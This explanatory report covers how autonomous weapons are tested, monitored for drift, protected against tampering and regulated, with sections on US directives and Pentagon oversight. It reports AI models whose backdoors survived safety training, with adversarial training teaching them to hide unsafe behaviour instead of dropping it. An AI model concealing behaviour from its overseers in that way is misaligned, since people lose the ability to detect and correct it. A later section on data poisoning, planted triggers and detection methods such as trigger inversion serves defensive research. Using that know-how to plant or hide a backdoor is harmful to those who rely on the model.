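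The X-62A returned to AI control in two campaigns in April 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that it followed AI commands without exceeding user-set limits. It made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*, and Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) says that the software used live infrared data to navigate to an airborne target. A year earlier, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had reported that the aircraft's tests lacked real sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents. The infrared flights addressed the lack of real sensors.

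### Why target choice is harder to supervise

Auto GCAS works because its designers can define a crash in terms of height, position and speed, and because pulling up nearly always helps. A monitor for target choice faces the same obstacle as formal verification, because nobody can write "do not attack civilians" as a rule about measurable quantities. The monitor would need its own recogniser, which would be about as hard to verify as the one it was checking.

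*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work on runtime assurance mostly dealt with collisions, road boundaries and similar dangers. It extends the method to a car's mission by checking whether a command would let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A weapon could use similar checks on its route, but they would not show whether it had chosen the right target.

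The monitor may also have no safe backup action. Missile defence has no safe default, and even a weapon that searches for targets can hold fire only if it still has time to turn away. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and needs four seconds to turn away must make its last check at least 200 metres from the target. If someone walks into view when the drone is 100 metres away, the monitor cannot turn it away in time.

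A monitor can still stop some bad attacks before that point. It can block attacks outside the permitted area or after the time limit, and these checks are precise. It can also block attacks when two sensors disagree or a familiarity score is too low, but these checks only reduce the number of errors.

### What changes after approval

A weapon can end up outside the conditions it was tested for without moving, if its software, sensors or surroundings change. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that recent X-62A tests combined outside software, safety constraints and extra hardware within three months. The aircraft will get a radar and new data links next, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Each new sensor gives the software inputs that earlier trials did not include.

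Retraining can also make a recogniser worse at something it used to do well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a weapon that developers trained on many landscapes but then repeatedly adjusted to suit one. It may then perform worse in the others, and nobody will notice if it is field-tested only in that one.

Regression testing is meant to catch such losses. After every change, testers repeat the old tests and compare the results with those of the previous version. They need to compare each class separately, as an invented example shows.

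| Class | Test images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military lorry | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | 4,700 (94%) |
| Tank | 4,900 | 4,410 (90%) | 4,606 (94%) |
| Ambulance | 100 | 95 (95%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,005 (90.1%) | 9,376 (93.8%) |

The update raises average accuracy by almost four percentage points but also increases the number of mislabeled ambulances sixfold. Ambulances make up only 1% of the images, so these errors barely affect the average.

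Testers can check whether such a fall is due to chance by looking only at the images on which the two versions differ. Suppose the update gets 27 ambulances wrong that the old version got right, and corrects two errors. If each change were equally likely to be a new error or a correction, the chance of at least 27 of the 29 being new errors would be less than one in a million. With only ten ambulances in the test set, the update might add three errors and correct none. All three changes would be errors one time in eight by chance, so the testers could not be sure that the update had made recognition of ambulances worse. They should therefore collect extra images of rare classes that matter, and reject an update that reduces accuracy on any of them, even if average accuracy rises.

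### Watching for drift

Even if the software stays the same, its performance may decline because the data changes, a problem known as drift. The data can change when snow falls, a lens gets scratched, or the enemy fits its vehicles with new armour. Drift monitoring compares recent data with data from the approval trials.

Familiarity scores are one possible signal. Suppose 5% of objects scored below the threshold in the trials, so that about 10 of the next 200 should do so. If the weapon finds 24, the excess is 4.5 times the standard deviation:

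√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

This would very rarely happen by chance if the objects were independent, though 24 lorries from one unusual convoy could cause it. The commander could then restrict the weapon to a smaller area, or require an operator to approve each target, until analysts found the cause.

A change in the scores doesn't always mean that accuracy has fallen, and accuracy can fall while the scores stay the same, for example if the enemy builds decoys that look exactly like familiar tanks. Analysts therefore need to identify the objects in a random sample of recordings themselves. This is difficult with single-use weapons, which destroy their recordings on impact unless they can transmit them first.

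### Fast updates and slow tests

Delaying an update can leave a weapon with a dangerous fault or vulnerable to a new enemy trick. But 300 trials at ten a day take a month, so if developers release a new version every two weeks, they will replace each version before finishing its trials.

Suppose the current version labels 2% of civilian vehicles as targets. An update has a 95% chance of reducing this to 0.5%, and a 5% chance of raising it to 20% because of a fault that nobody has noticed. The expected error rate after the update is

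0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.5%

The updated weapon performs better on average but is less predictable. The commander used to know the rate was 2%, and now it could be either 0.5% or 20%.

A quick regression test can reduce this risk even if it is imperfect. If it catches four out of five bad updates, and the armed forces keep the old version in those cases, the expected rate becomes

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.8%

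The chance of ending up with the 20% version falls from 5% to 1%. This works only if the old version remains available and a digital signature or similar check confirms that the update comes from the developer.

Armed forces could also release an update in stages, much like the junior-doctor approach that Porter and colleagues recommend for systems that are hard to test. They would allow the new version a larger area and a longer time limit as it completed more trials. The US directive has its own rules on retesting modified systems. Evidence about a separate runtime monitor would still apply to the new version if the monitor and the vehicle it controls stayed the same, but evidence about the recogniser would not.

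Staged release is least attractive for urgent updates. If a new decoy has made the old recogniser unreliable, commanders will want to use the replacement everywhere at once. Until the replacement has completed enough trials, it is safer to restrict both versions or to stop using the weapon where those decoys are common.

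## How can weapons and their software be protected from tampering and sabotage?

Engineers protect weapons mainly with cryptography, which lets a weapon reject software and commands that do not come from its owner. Separating programs from one another can also contain an attack. In one American experiment, a helicopter kept flying safely while attackers controlled part of its software. But these methods cannot stop an authorised person from misusing their access or reveal a fault planted in a neural network during training. Researchers can detect some planted faults but cannot yet be sure of removing them.

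### Theft, takeover and sabotage

An enemy who captures a weapon may steal secrets by reading its software and data. An attacker may also take over a working weapon by altering it or sending it false commands, or sabotage it during development, for example by corrupting its training data. *AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR study by Puscas, sorts attacks on AI by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft damages confidentiality, while takeover and sabotage damage integrity. Jamming damages availability, and protection against tampering does little to prevent it.

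Theft can make tampering and sabotage easier. Suppose an enemy captures one drone from a fleet of 1,000. If the whole fleet uses the same secret key to check commands, anyone who extracts it could send commands to the other 999. If each drone has its own key, the stolen key won't work on the others. The captured software may also contain flaws that the whole fleet shares, and a saboteur can learn from the labels on the parts which suppliers to approach. An enemy with a copy of the target recogniser can also test decoys and adversarial examples until one fools it.

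Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, recommend using several different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly, so that an adversary who obtains one cannot rely on it in battle. This would limit the damage from a stolen model, but each model would need its own trials. They also point out that an adversary may not need to steal anything. If developers start from a public model, anybody can download and study it. Adapting that model to military images changes only a small part of the network, so the adapted version would probably keep the original's weaknesses.

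### What captured drones have revealed

In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. The United States confirmed that it had lost a drone and asked for it back. Iran said that its electronic warfare unit had taken control of the aircraft, and an Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had fed false signals to its satellite navigation. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published evidence that would settle whether Iran took control of the drone.

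It is also unclear how much Iran learned. Iran claimed to have decoded the drone's data and later showed what it called working copies. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone and said its design was based on the RQ-170. This suggests that Iran could copy the aircraft's shape, but it does not show that anyone had read the encrypted files.

In Ukraine, both sides routinely take apart the drones they recover. CNN reported in 2023 that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, 40 of the 52 components removed from an Iranian-made Shahed-136 appeared to come from American companies. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published a parts list for the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it says can find and select targets by itself. It identified the main computer as a Chinese board with a module made by Nvidia, an American chip company. The claim about the drone's autonomy comes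 from one of the warring parties and is harder to check than its hardware. The list also does not show whether anyone extracted the drone's recogniser, and an intelligence service would have good reason to keep that secret.

### The layers of protection

A weapon that flies into enemy territory will eventually be captured, so its designers should plan for that. Anti-tamper measures prevent, detect or respond to unauthorised access to a system's hardware, software or data.

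Several of them rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. To sign a file, the developer combines its hash with a private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

The weapon then checks the signature with a matching public key:

Verify(public key, H(file), s)

The signature check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signer had the private key. An enemy who finds the public key in a captured weapon can use it to check signatures but not to create them.

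A hardware root of trust is a small, protected part of a chip that holds the public key, or its hash, and the weapon's first start-up instructions. Nobody can rewrite them after manufacture. The other checks depend on this because an intruder who could alter the checking program could make it approve anything.

Secure start-up checks each piece of software before running it. The root of trust checks the signature on the first program. That program checks the operating system, which checks the recogniser and the mission software. If a signature is wrong, the weapon stops or loads a limited recovery program.

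A signed update has to pass the same test before the weapon installs it. The weapon also keeps a version counter that only goes up, so it will reject a genuine but outdated version with a known flaw. The counter also makes it harder to return to the old software after a bad update, but the developer can do so by signing the old software again under a new version number.

Encrypted storage scrambles the recogniser, maps and records. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need, on average,

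2¹²⁷ / 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ seconds

or about five billion billion years. An intruder will therefore look for the key instead of guessing it, and the weapon has to carry the key in order to use its own data.

Tamper sensors protect that key by triggering a circuit that erases it when they detect signs of intrusion, such as someone opening the case. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second and makes all the encrypted data useless. A hard knock or a fault can also set off the sensors. If each of 5,000 stored missiles has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm each year, about ten a year will lose their keys and need servicing.

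Authenticated links protect commands sent by radio. The sender attaches a tag to each one:

t = MAC(k, n, m)

Here m is the command, k is a secret key that the sender shares with the weapon, and n is a counter. The weapon recalculates the tag and rejects the command if the result differs from the tag it received. It also rejects any command whose counter is no higher than the last, so an enemy cannot record a genuine command and reuse it.

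### Following one altered update

Suppose a developer issues version 12 of a weapon's recognition software, and someone at a supply depot alters the file so that it labels ambulances as military lorries. The following checks should reject the altered file.

1. The depot's loading equipment calculates the file's hash. It does not match the hash that the developer signed, so the equipment refuses to load the file.
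2. If the loading equipment is also compromised, the weapon repeats the check. The signature fails again, and the weapon keeps version 11.
3. If the intruder has signed the altered file with a different private key, the signature does not match the public key in the root of trust.
4. If the altered file reaches the weapon's memory without going through the update process, secure start-up detects it the next time the weapon is switched on.
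5. Before launch, the control station asks the weapon for a signed list of the software it is running. If the list differs from the approved one, the crew do not launch.

All five checks compare the file with the version the developer signed, so they would miss any tampering that happened before signing. In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into a program that the American software company SolarWinds was preparing for release. The company signed the program without noticing the code, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

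As a precaution, two separate teams can build the program from the same source code and compare the hashes of their builds. A mismatch may mean someone has interfered with one of the builds. But the hashes will match even if a harmful change is already in the source code or the training data.

### What each layer cannot do

| Layer | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Gives the other checks a fixed starting point | Correct a flaw that was in the chip when it left the factory |
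| Secure start-up | Blocks altered software when the weapon starts | Stop an attack on approved software that is already running |
| Signed updates | Show that the holder of the signing key approved a file | Show that the file is safe or that the key is still secret |
| Encrypted storage | Hides the data in a captured weapon | Hide it from someone who obtains the key |
| Tamper sensing | Erases keys when it detects an intrusion | Work without power or detect every intrusion |
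| Authenticated links | Reject forged commands | Prevent jamming or verify what the sensors see |

None of these layers can stop an officer with valid credentials from entering the wrong target area, or an authorised developer from signing a harmful update. Requiring two people to approve each update helps only if the second person checks the update rather than relying on the first person's approval.

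### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on cybersecurity tests of major American weapons in development in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Testers playing the enemy took control relatively easily and mostly went unnoticed. In one case, two testers got in within an hour and had full control within a day. In another, the testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a GAO presentation on the review, stressed that basic tactics had been enough. Such weapons therefore needed ordinary security precautions more than advanced cryptography.

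According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), the Department of Defense had concentrated on protecting its office networks and computers instead of its weapons, so it had probably built a whole generation of weapons without adequately considering cyber-security. In tests, one weapon did keep out remote users, though not insiders, the journalist Lygaas noted. He also reported GAO's warning that the known flaws were probably only a fraction of the total, because the tests were limited.

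Some flaws remained even after they had been reported. One assessment found that a programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities in an earlier report. Chitikila listed a tendency to discount test results as one of the cultural problems.

GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many were autonomous. In 2020, its annual assessment found that weapon programmes were still applying cyber-security practices inconsistently. A follow-up in March 2021 found more testing, better guidance and easier access to experts. But three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had awarded those contracts without any cyber-security requirements. Contractors have little reason to add protection that their contracts don't require, and adding it later usually costs more.

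### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme showed that engineers can add strong protection to an existing vehicle. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and other experts then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

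*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 a red team broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. The designers had built it for safety but not for security.

The new version ran on seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what each program may access. Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4 follows its specification, which was feasible because it has only about 10,000 lines of code. They also proved that, when seL4 is suitably configured, no program can gain more access than the configuration allows or change data without permission.

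Boeing's engineers first moved the old software from the mission computer, which handled communications and the camera, into a single sealed compartment. This added no security by itself, but it let them divide the software into several compartments connected by narrow channels. They then rewrote the most important parts, including the communications and encryption, in a language that rules out many common programming errors. They left the camera software and its flaws unchanged in a separate compartment.

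In February 2017, the red team attacked the helicopter during a flight in Arizona. The team had all the code and documentation, and the defenders had given it full control of the camera compartment in advance. It attacked the mission computer with malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick. These attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course without the safety pilot touching the controls. According to DARPA (2025), two test pilots were on board and noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

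This is strong evidence that the compartments worked, because the attackers started with far more help than a real enemy would normally have. In August 2021, DARPA also invited hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, to attack the quadcopter. They failed, according to Gernot (2021), who was writing on seL4's mailing list and had a stake in the result.

The proofs cover much less than the whole aircraft. The engineers assumed the encryption was sound and did not consider jamming. The argument linking the kernel's proven properties to the security of the complete system was also informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitors used alone. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of the seL4 kernel with its drone mission software.

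Separating programs would protect a weapon less well than it protected the helicopter. The attackers in the helicopter's camera compartment could at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checks data before using it. A program can fairly easily reject an impossible position or speed. But if the compartment contained a target recogniser, attackers could label a picture of a bus as a tank, and no simple program could tell that the label was wrong. The compartments could still prevent a corrupted recogniser from changing the permitted area or switching off the runtime monitor.

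### Poisoned data and backdoors

Someone who can change a small part of the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, so that the model learns its normal task but gives a particular wrong answer whenever it detects a chosen trigger. The trigger need not be a visible mark. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that normally drove to its target but pursued an obstacle instead when other objects moved in a certain formation around it.

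Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test images do not contain the trigger. Suppose a clean recogniser labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly and one with a backdoor labels 9,395, a difference nobody would notice. In the formula for the overall failure rate, F = Σ p(s) · f(s), the trigger is a situation whose failure rate, f(s), is near 100% but whose share of the trials, p(s), is 0%. Once the weapon is in use, the enemy can decide how often that situation arises.

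Checking the training data by eye is not much better. Reese and colleagues cite research in which poisoning as little as 0.005% of the data was enough, which would be five images out of 100,000. An inspector who looked at 1,000 images chosen at random would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one of them:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

In some attacks, every poisoned image also has a correct label and looks normal, so the inspector could see all five and not notice anything.

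Developers who start from a model that someone else trained may never see its training data. A backdoor in that model can survive retraining for a new task. The retrained model can also pass every signature check, because the developer signs it without knowing about the backdoor.

### How to look for a hidden trigger

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in finished models. Reese and colleagues report that two main methods emerged from it.

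Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal numbers, or weights, without showing the model any images. It is fast and works best on small models when developers have clean and backdoored examples to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

For each class, trigger inversion searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. Suppose the search has to change about 900 pixels to make the model classify other images as "tank", "bus" or "ambulance", but only 40 to make it classify them as "lorry". The model may then have a backdoor that makes it classify images as "lorry", and the 40-pixel pattern is an estimate of the trigger. The search takes much more computing power than weight analysis. It also works less well if the trigger is large, changes from image to image or looks like something ordinary.

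### What TrojAI achieved

To compare detectors, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained sets of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret on its own computers. Research teams submitted programs to tell the two kinds apart. The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in several rounds. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one.

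| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Simulated agents that learn by trial and error | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of computer network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These are good results for a problem that few papers had addressed when the programme began. But they are the best scores in each case, and another team's detector scored only 0.61 in one of the early image rounds.

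A detector with a score of 0.92 also raises many false alarms. If the scores it gives to clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of backdoored models will also flag about 37% of clean ones. Suppose ten models out of 1,000 have backdoors. The detector would flag nine or ten of them along with about 360 clean models, so a flagged model would still have only a 2.6% chance of having a backdoor. For a model that passed, the chance would fall from 1% to about 0.08%, but only if the detector can find that kind of backdoor.

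Detectors may do worse against unfamiliar backdoors. Researchers took four language-model detectors that had perfect scores and tested them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. Less reliable backdoors matter because an enemy who can show the trigger to many weapons may be satisfied with one that works only some of the time.

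Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that acted like triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. Radar recognisers that identify vehicles by the ground around them have a similar weakness. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut even if nobody planted it, so developers should correct it.

TrojAI covered neither AI agents nor models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results may not apply to planners such as Scout AI's Fury.

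After finding a backdoor, developers can retrain the model, reject suspicious inputs or try to correct the model's response to them. These methods can make a backdoor less effective, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. They also describe language models whose backdoors survived safety training. In some cases, training on adversarial examples taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. For a weapon, discarding the model and training a new one on data with a known history would usually be safer, although this is expensive and the new data could also be poisoned.

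### Records that nobody can secretly change

After a mistaken attack, investigators need to know what the weapon detected and what it did. People's memories are unreliable. The USS Vincennes inquiry found that crew members remembered a climbing airliner as descending. Feldman and colleagues argue that weapons should record their inputs and link them to each action. For an autonomous weapon, a useful record would include the sensor image, the label and its score, the software version, the weapon's position and any commands it received.

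A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible by linking the records together. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the records, the weapon calculates a code for each one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each code depends on its record and on the code before it. If somebody alters record 40, its code changes, and so does every code after it. The owner could hide the change by recalculating those codes, so someone else should hold a copy of the originals. If that person already has the code for record 60, the forged chain will not match it.

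*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes using independent custody of the codes to check compliance with a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The two may differ only in their software, which armed forces would not let inspectors read and could quickly replace after an inspection. The paper therefore suggests checking after each attack whether a person ordered it.

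1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order to attack.
3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which has also recorded the time of firing.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, while the country keeps the records.
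5. If there are doubts about an attack, the country hands over the record, and the inspectors check that it produces the same hash.

If the weapon fired before the operator gave the order, the order cannot have caused the attack. The hashes reveal nothing about the fighting, so a country can hand them over without giving away military secrets.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that inspectors could wait months, until the records no longer matter militarily, and then choose attacks to examine, either at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human. For a weapon that destroys itself on impact, he suggests sending the data to the control station before the attack. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the price of the weapons. That seems plausible for large aircraft but less so for drones that cost a few hundred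 dollars.

Suppose a country logs 1,000 attacks, ten of which had no human control, and inspectors examine 100 at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But the country could keep the illegal attacks out of the log by using unregistered weapons. It could also film an operator approving all of the software's suggested targets without looking at them. The hash would prove that nobody had altered the recording, but not that the operator had made a real decision. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and to build and test the system.

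Armed forces could use the same kind of log for autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. If the log survived and the weapon's clock and position estimate were accurate, investigators could use it to check whether the weapon had left its permitted area, run an unapproved version of its software or attacked after its time limit. They could not use it to determine whether a target was lawful.

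## Are these safeguards required, and are they used?

The United States requires realistic testing, protection against tampering, and limits on where and when an autonomous weapon can attack. It does not specifically require a weapon to detect unfamiliar inputs. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut the staff who oversee testing and sped up some approvals, and there is little public evidence of how closely it follows its own rules. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, countries agreed only to spend two more years developing an international instrument.

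### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the January 2023 directive that also defines autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The directive doesn't specify a number of trials or a failure rate, so officials could decide that either 30 or 3,000 trials without a failure are sufficient.

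A weapon must also complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is simple for limits on time and area, but harder for an unfamiliar vehicle, because the weapon would first have to detect that the vehicle was unfamiliar.

The directive does not mention out-of-distribution detection. Its nearest provision is a check, before a weapon enters service, that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, use and "data inputs". A programme could satisfy this by analysing recordings once a month. That might reveal that the enemy had new vehicles, but it would not stop the weapon from attacking the first one it encountered.

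Anti-tamper mechanisms and cyber-security must be appropriate to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. This lets developers protect a long-range missile more heavily than a cheap drone. But if the two share a target recogniser, an enemy who captures the drone can study the recogniser.

| Remedy | What the directive requires | What it does not specify |
|---|---|---|
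| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Monitoring of data inputs; ending an attack or asking the operator when limits cannot be met | Whether the weapon must check that an object is familiar before attacking |
| Better testing | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and further tests after changes | How many trials to run or what failure rate to accept |
| Protection against tampering | Anti-tamper mechanisms, cyber-security and repeated cyber tests | Which mechanisms a particular weapon needs |
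| Image processing | AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing | How to deal with clutter and ordinary decoys |

### Retesting a weapon that has changed

After a weapon's first operational tests, developers must test any further change to check that it has not weakened "critical safety features". They should use automated tools where they can. Any new operating state, such as a new search mode, needs its own tests. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

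These rules suit conventional software better than neural networks. Retraining a recogniser may change which objects a weapon attacks without changing its operating states, so the weapon would still search, track and attack in the same order. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the amount of testing would depend largely on whether officials regard the network's ability to recognise ambulances, for example, as a critical safety feature.

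The department also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, partly so that they can correct unintended behaviour. Both requirements are reasonable, but the directive doesn't explain what to do when an urgent correction is ready but hasn't been tested yet.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

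At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They also check that the weapon's method for choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. By the second review, developers must have done the tests and put the protections in place.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people
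- similarly supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The second exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles. It removes only the extra review, and exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and protection against tampering. But the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason to doubt that an operator's supervision makes a weapon safe enough to skip that review.

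The first exemption depends on whether an operator selects the targets, which can be hard to determine. Tan sees a critical gap here, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Two drones with identical hardware may need different approvals if an operator must choose targets for one but not the other. If a software update gave the operator-controlled drone an autonomous mode, it would need senior review unless another exemption applied.

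A weapon that has passed review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change "substantially", a word the directive does not define. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate requirement to test.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

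Under the directive, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of major programmes, sets standards for realistic tests and helps to decide when a changed weapon needs more testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, roughly half its previous size. The armed services carry out most of the tests and still have their own test organisations, so the cut mainly affects independent checking. This matters because a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to accept a short test.

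In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the strategy prioritises speed and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. It also set up a board that can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but not requirements set by law. One such law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production. Many small drones are not major programmes, so that law does less to stop the board from waiving their testing.

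Hegseth defended the approach in a speech that month, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR. Soldiers may die for lack of a weapon that would have protected them. But nobody can tell whether delay would do more harm than the weapon's mistakes without estimating how often the weapon makes them, and testing is the main way to do that.

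The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to write a new directive on autonomous weapons, but it does not appear to have published one by 2 December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the directive without releasing it. A defence law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may know more than the public. Until a new directive is published, the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the American rules.

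Approvals have already become faster for counter-drone systems, only some of which are autonomous. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues.

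Some of this is compatible with careful testing. Repeating an identical review wastes time, and a conditional approval can work like a staged release if it limits where crews use the weapon. But the memorandum also directs officials to draw on approvals and test results from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. Two bases may face the same model of drone in very different surroundings. A system tested in a desert may perform worse beside an airport, where birds, light aircraft and buildings add clutter.

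Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. Congress would have to authorise it, although the planners believe Hegseth could delegate some powers without new legislation.

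A single command could improve testing by pooling trial data and test ranges, so that when one unit found a fault, all the others would learn of it. It could also spread a faulty recogniser to every service at once. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention testing. The mission is only one sentence long, so the omission is weak evidence of how the command will behave. Congress could remove the doubt by writing test requirements into the law that creates the command.

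Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, expressed concern in a letter on 21 September that Pentagon agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### What ten projects can tell us

GAO, the auditor that had earlier found weak passwords in American weapons, published its study on 14 October 2026. It examined "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach includes six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included target recognition, surveillance and tools to help with tactical decisions, so not all of them were weapons.

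KJZZ gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The first row is not necessarily bad news, because a responsible team should look for risks, and most projects that use AI in combat have some. The four teams that reported none may have had safer projects, or may not have looked hard enough.

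The third row is more worrying, because drift can make a recogniser less accurate after it has passed its tests. But "don't know" does not rule out monitoring, since some of the projects were at an early stage and the developers may not have planned it yet.

Ten answers are also too few to describe the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. If the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would mean that the share of all uses with that answer could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence, or about 25 to 245 of the 378. But the auditors did not pick them at random, so even this range is not a valid estimate. The survey shows that some projects have gaps, but it cannot show how common those gaps are, let alone how often autonomous weapons lack monitoring.

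Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not formal instructions. They are closer to a requirement for autonomous weapons than for other uses of AI, such as surveillance tools, because the 2023 directive requires the AI in these weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for putting the tenets into practice. The directive also relies on that plan to define "robust AI".

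Military Times reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. A working council that helps parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

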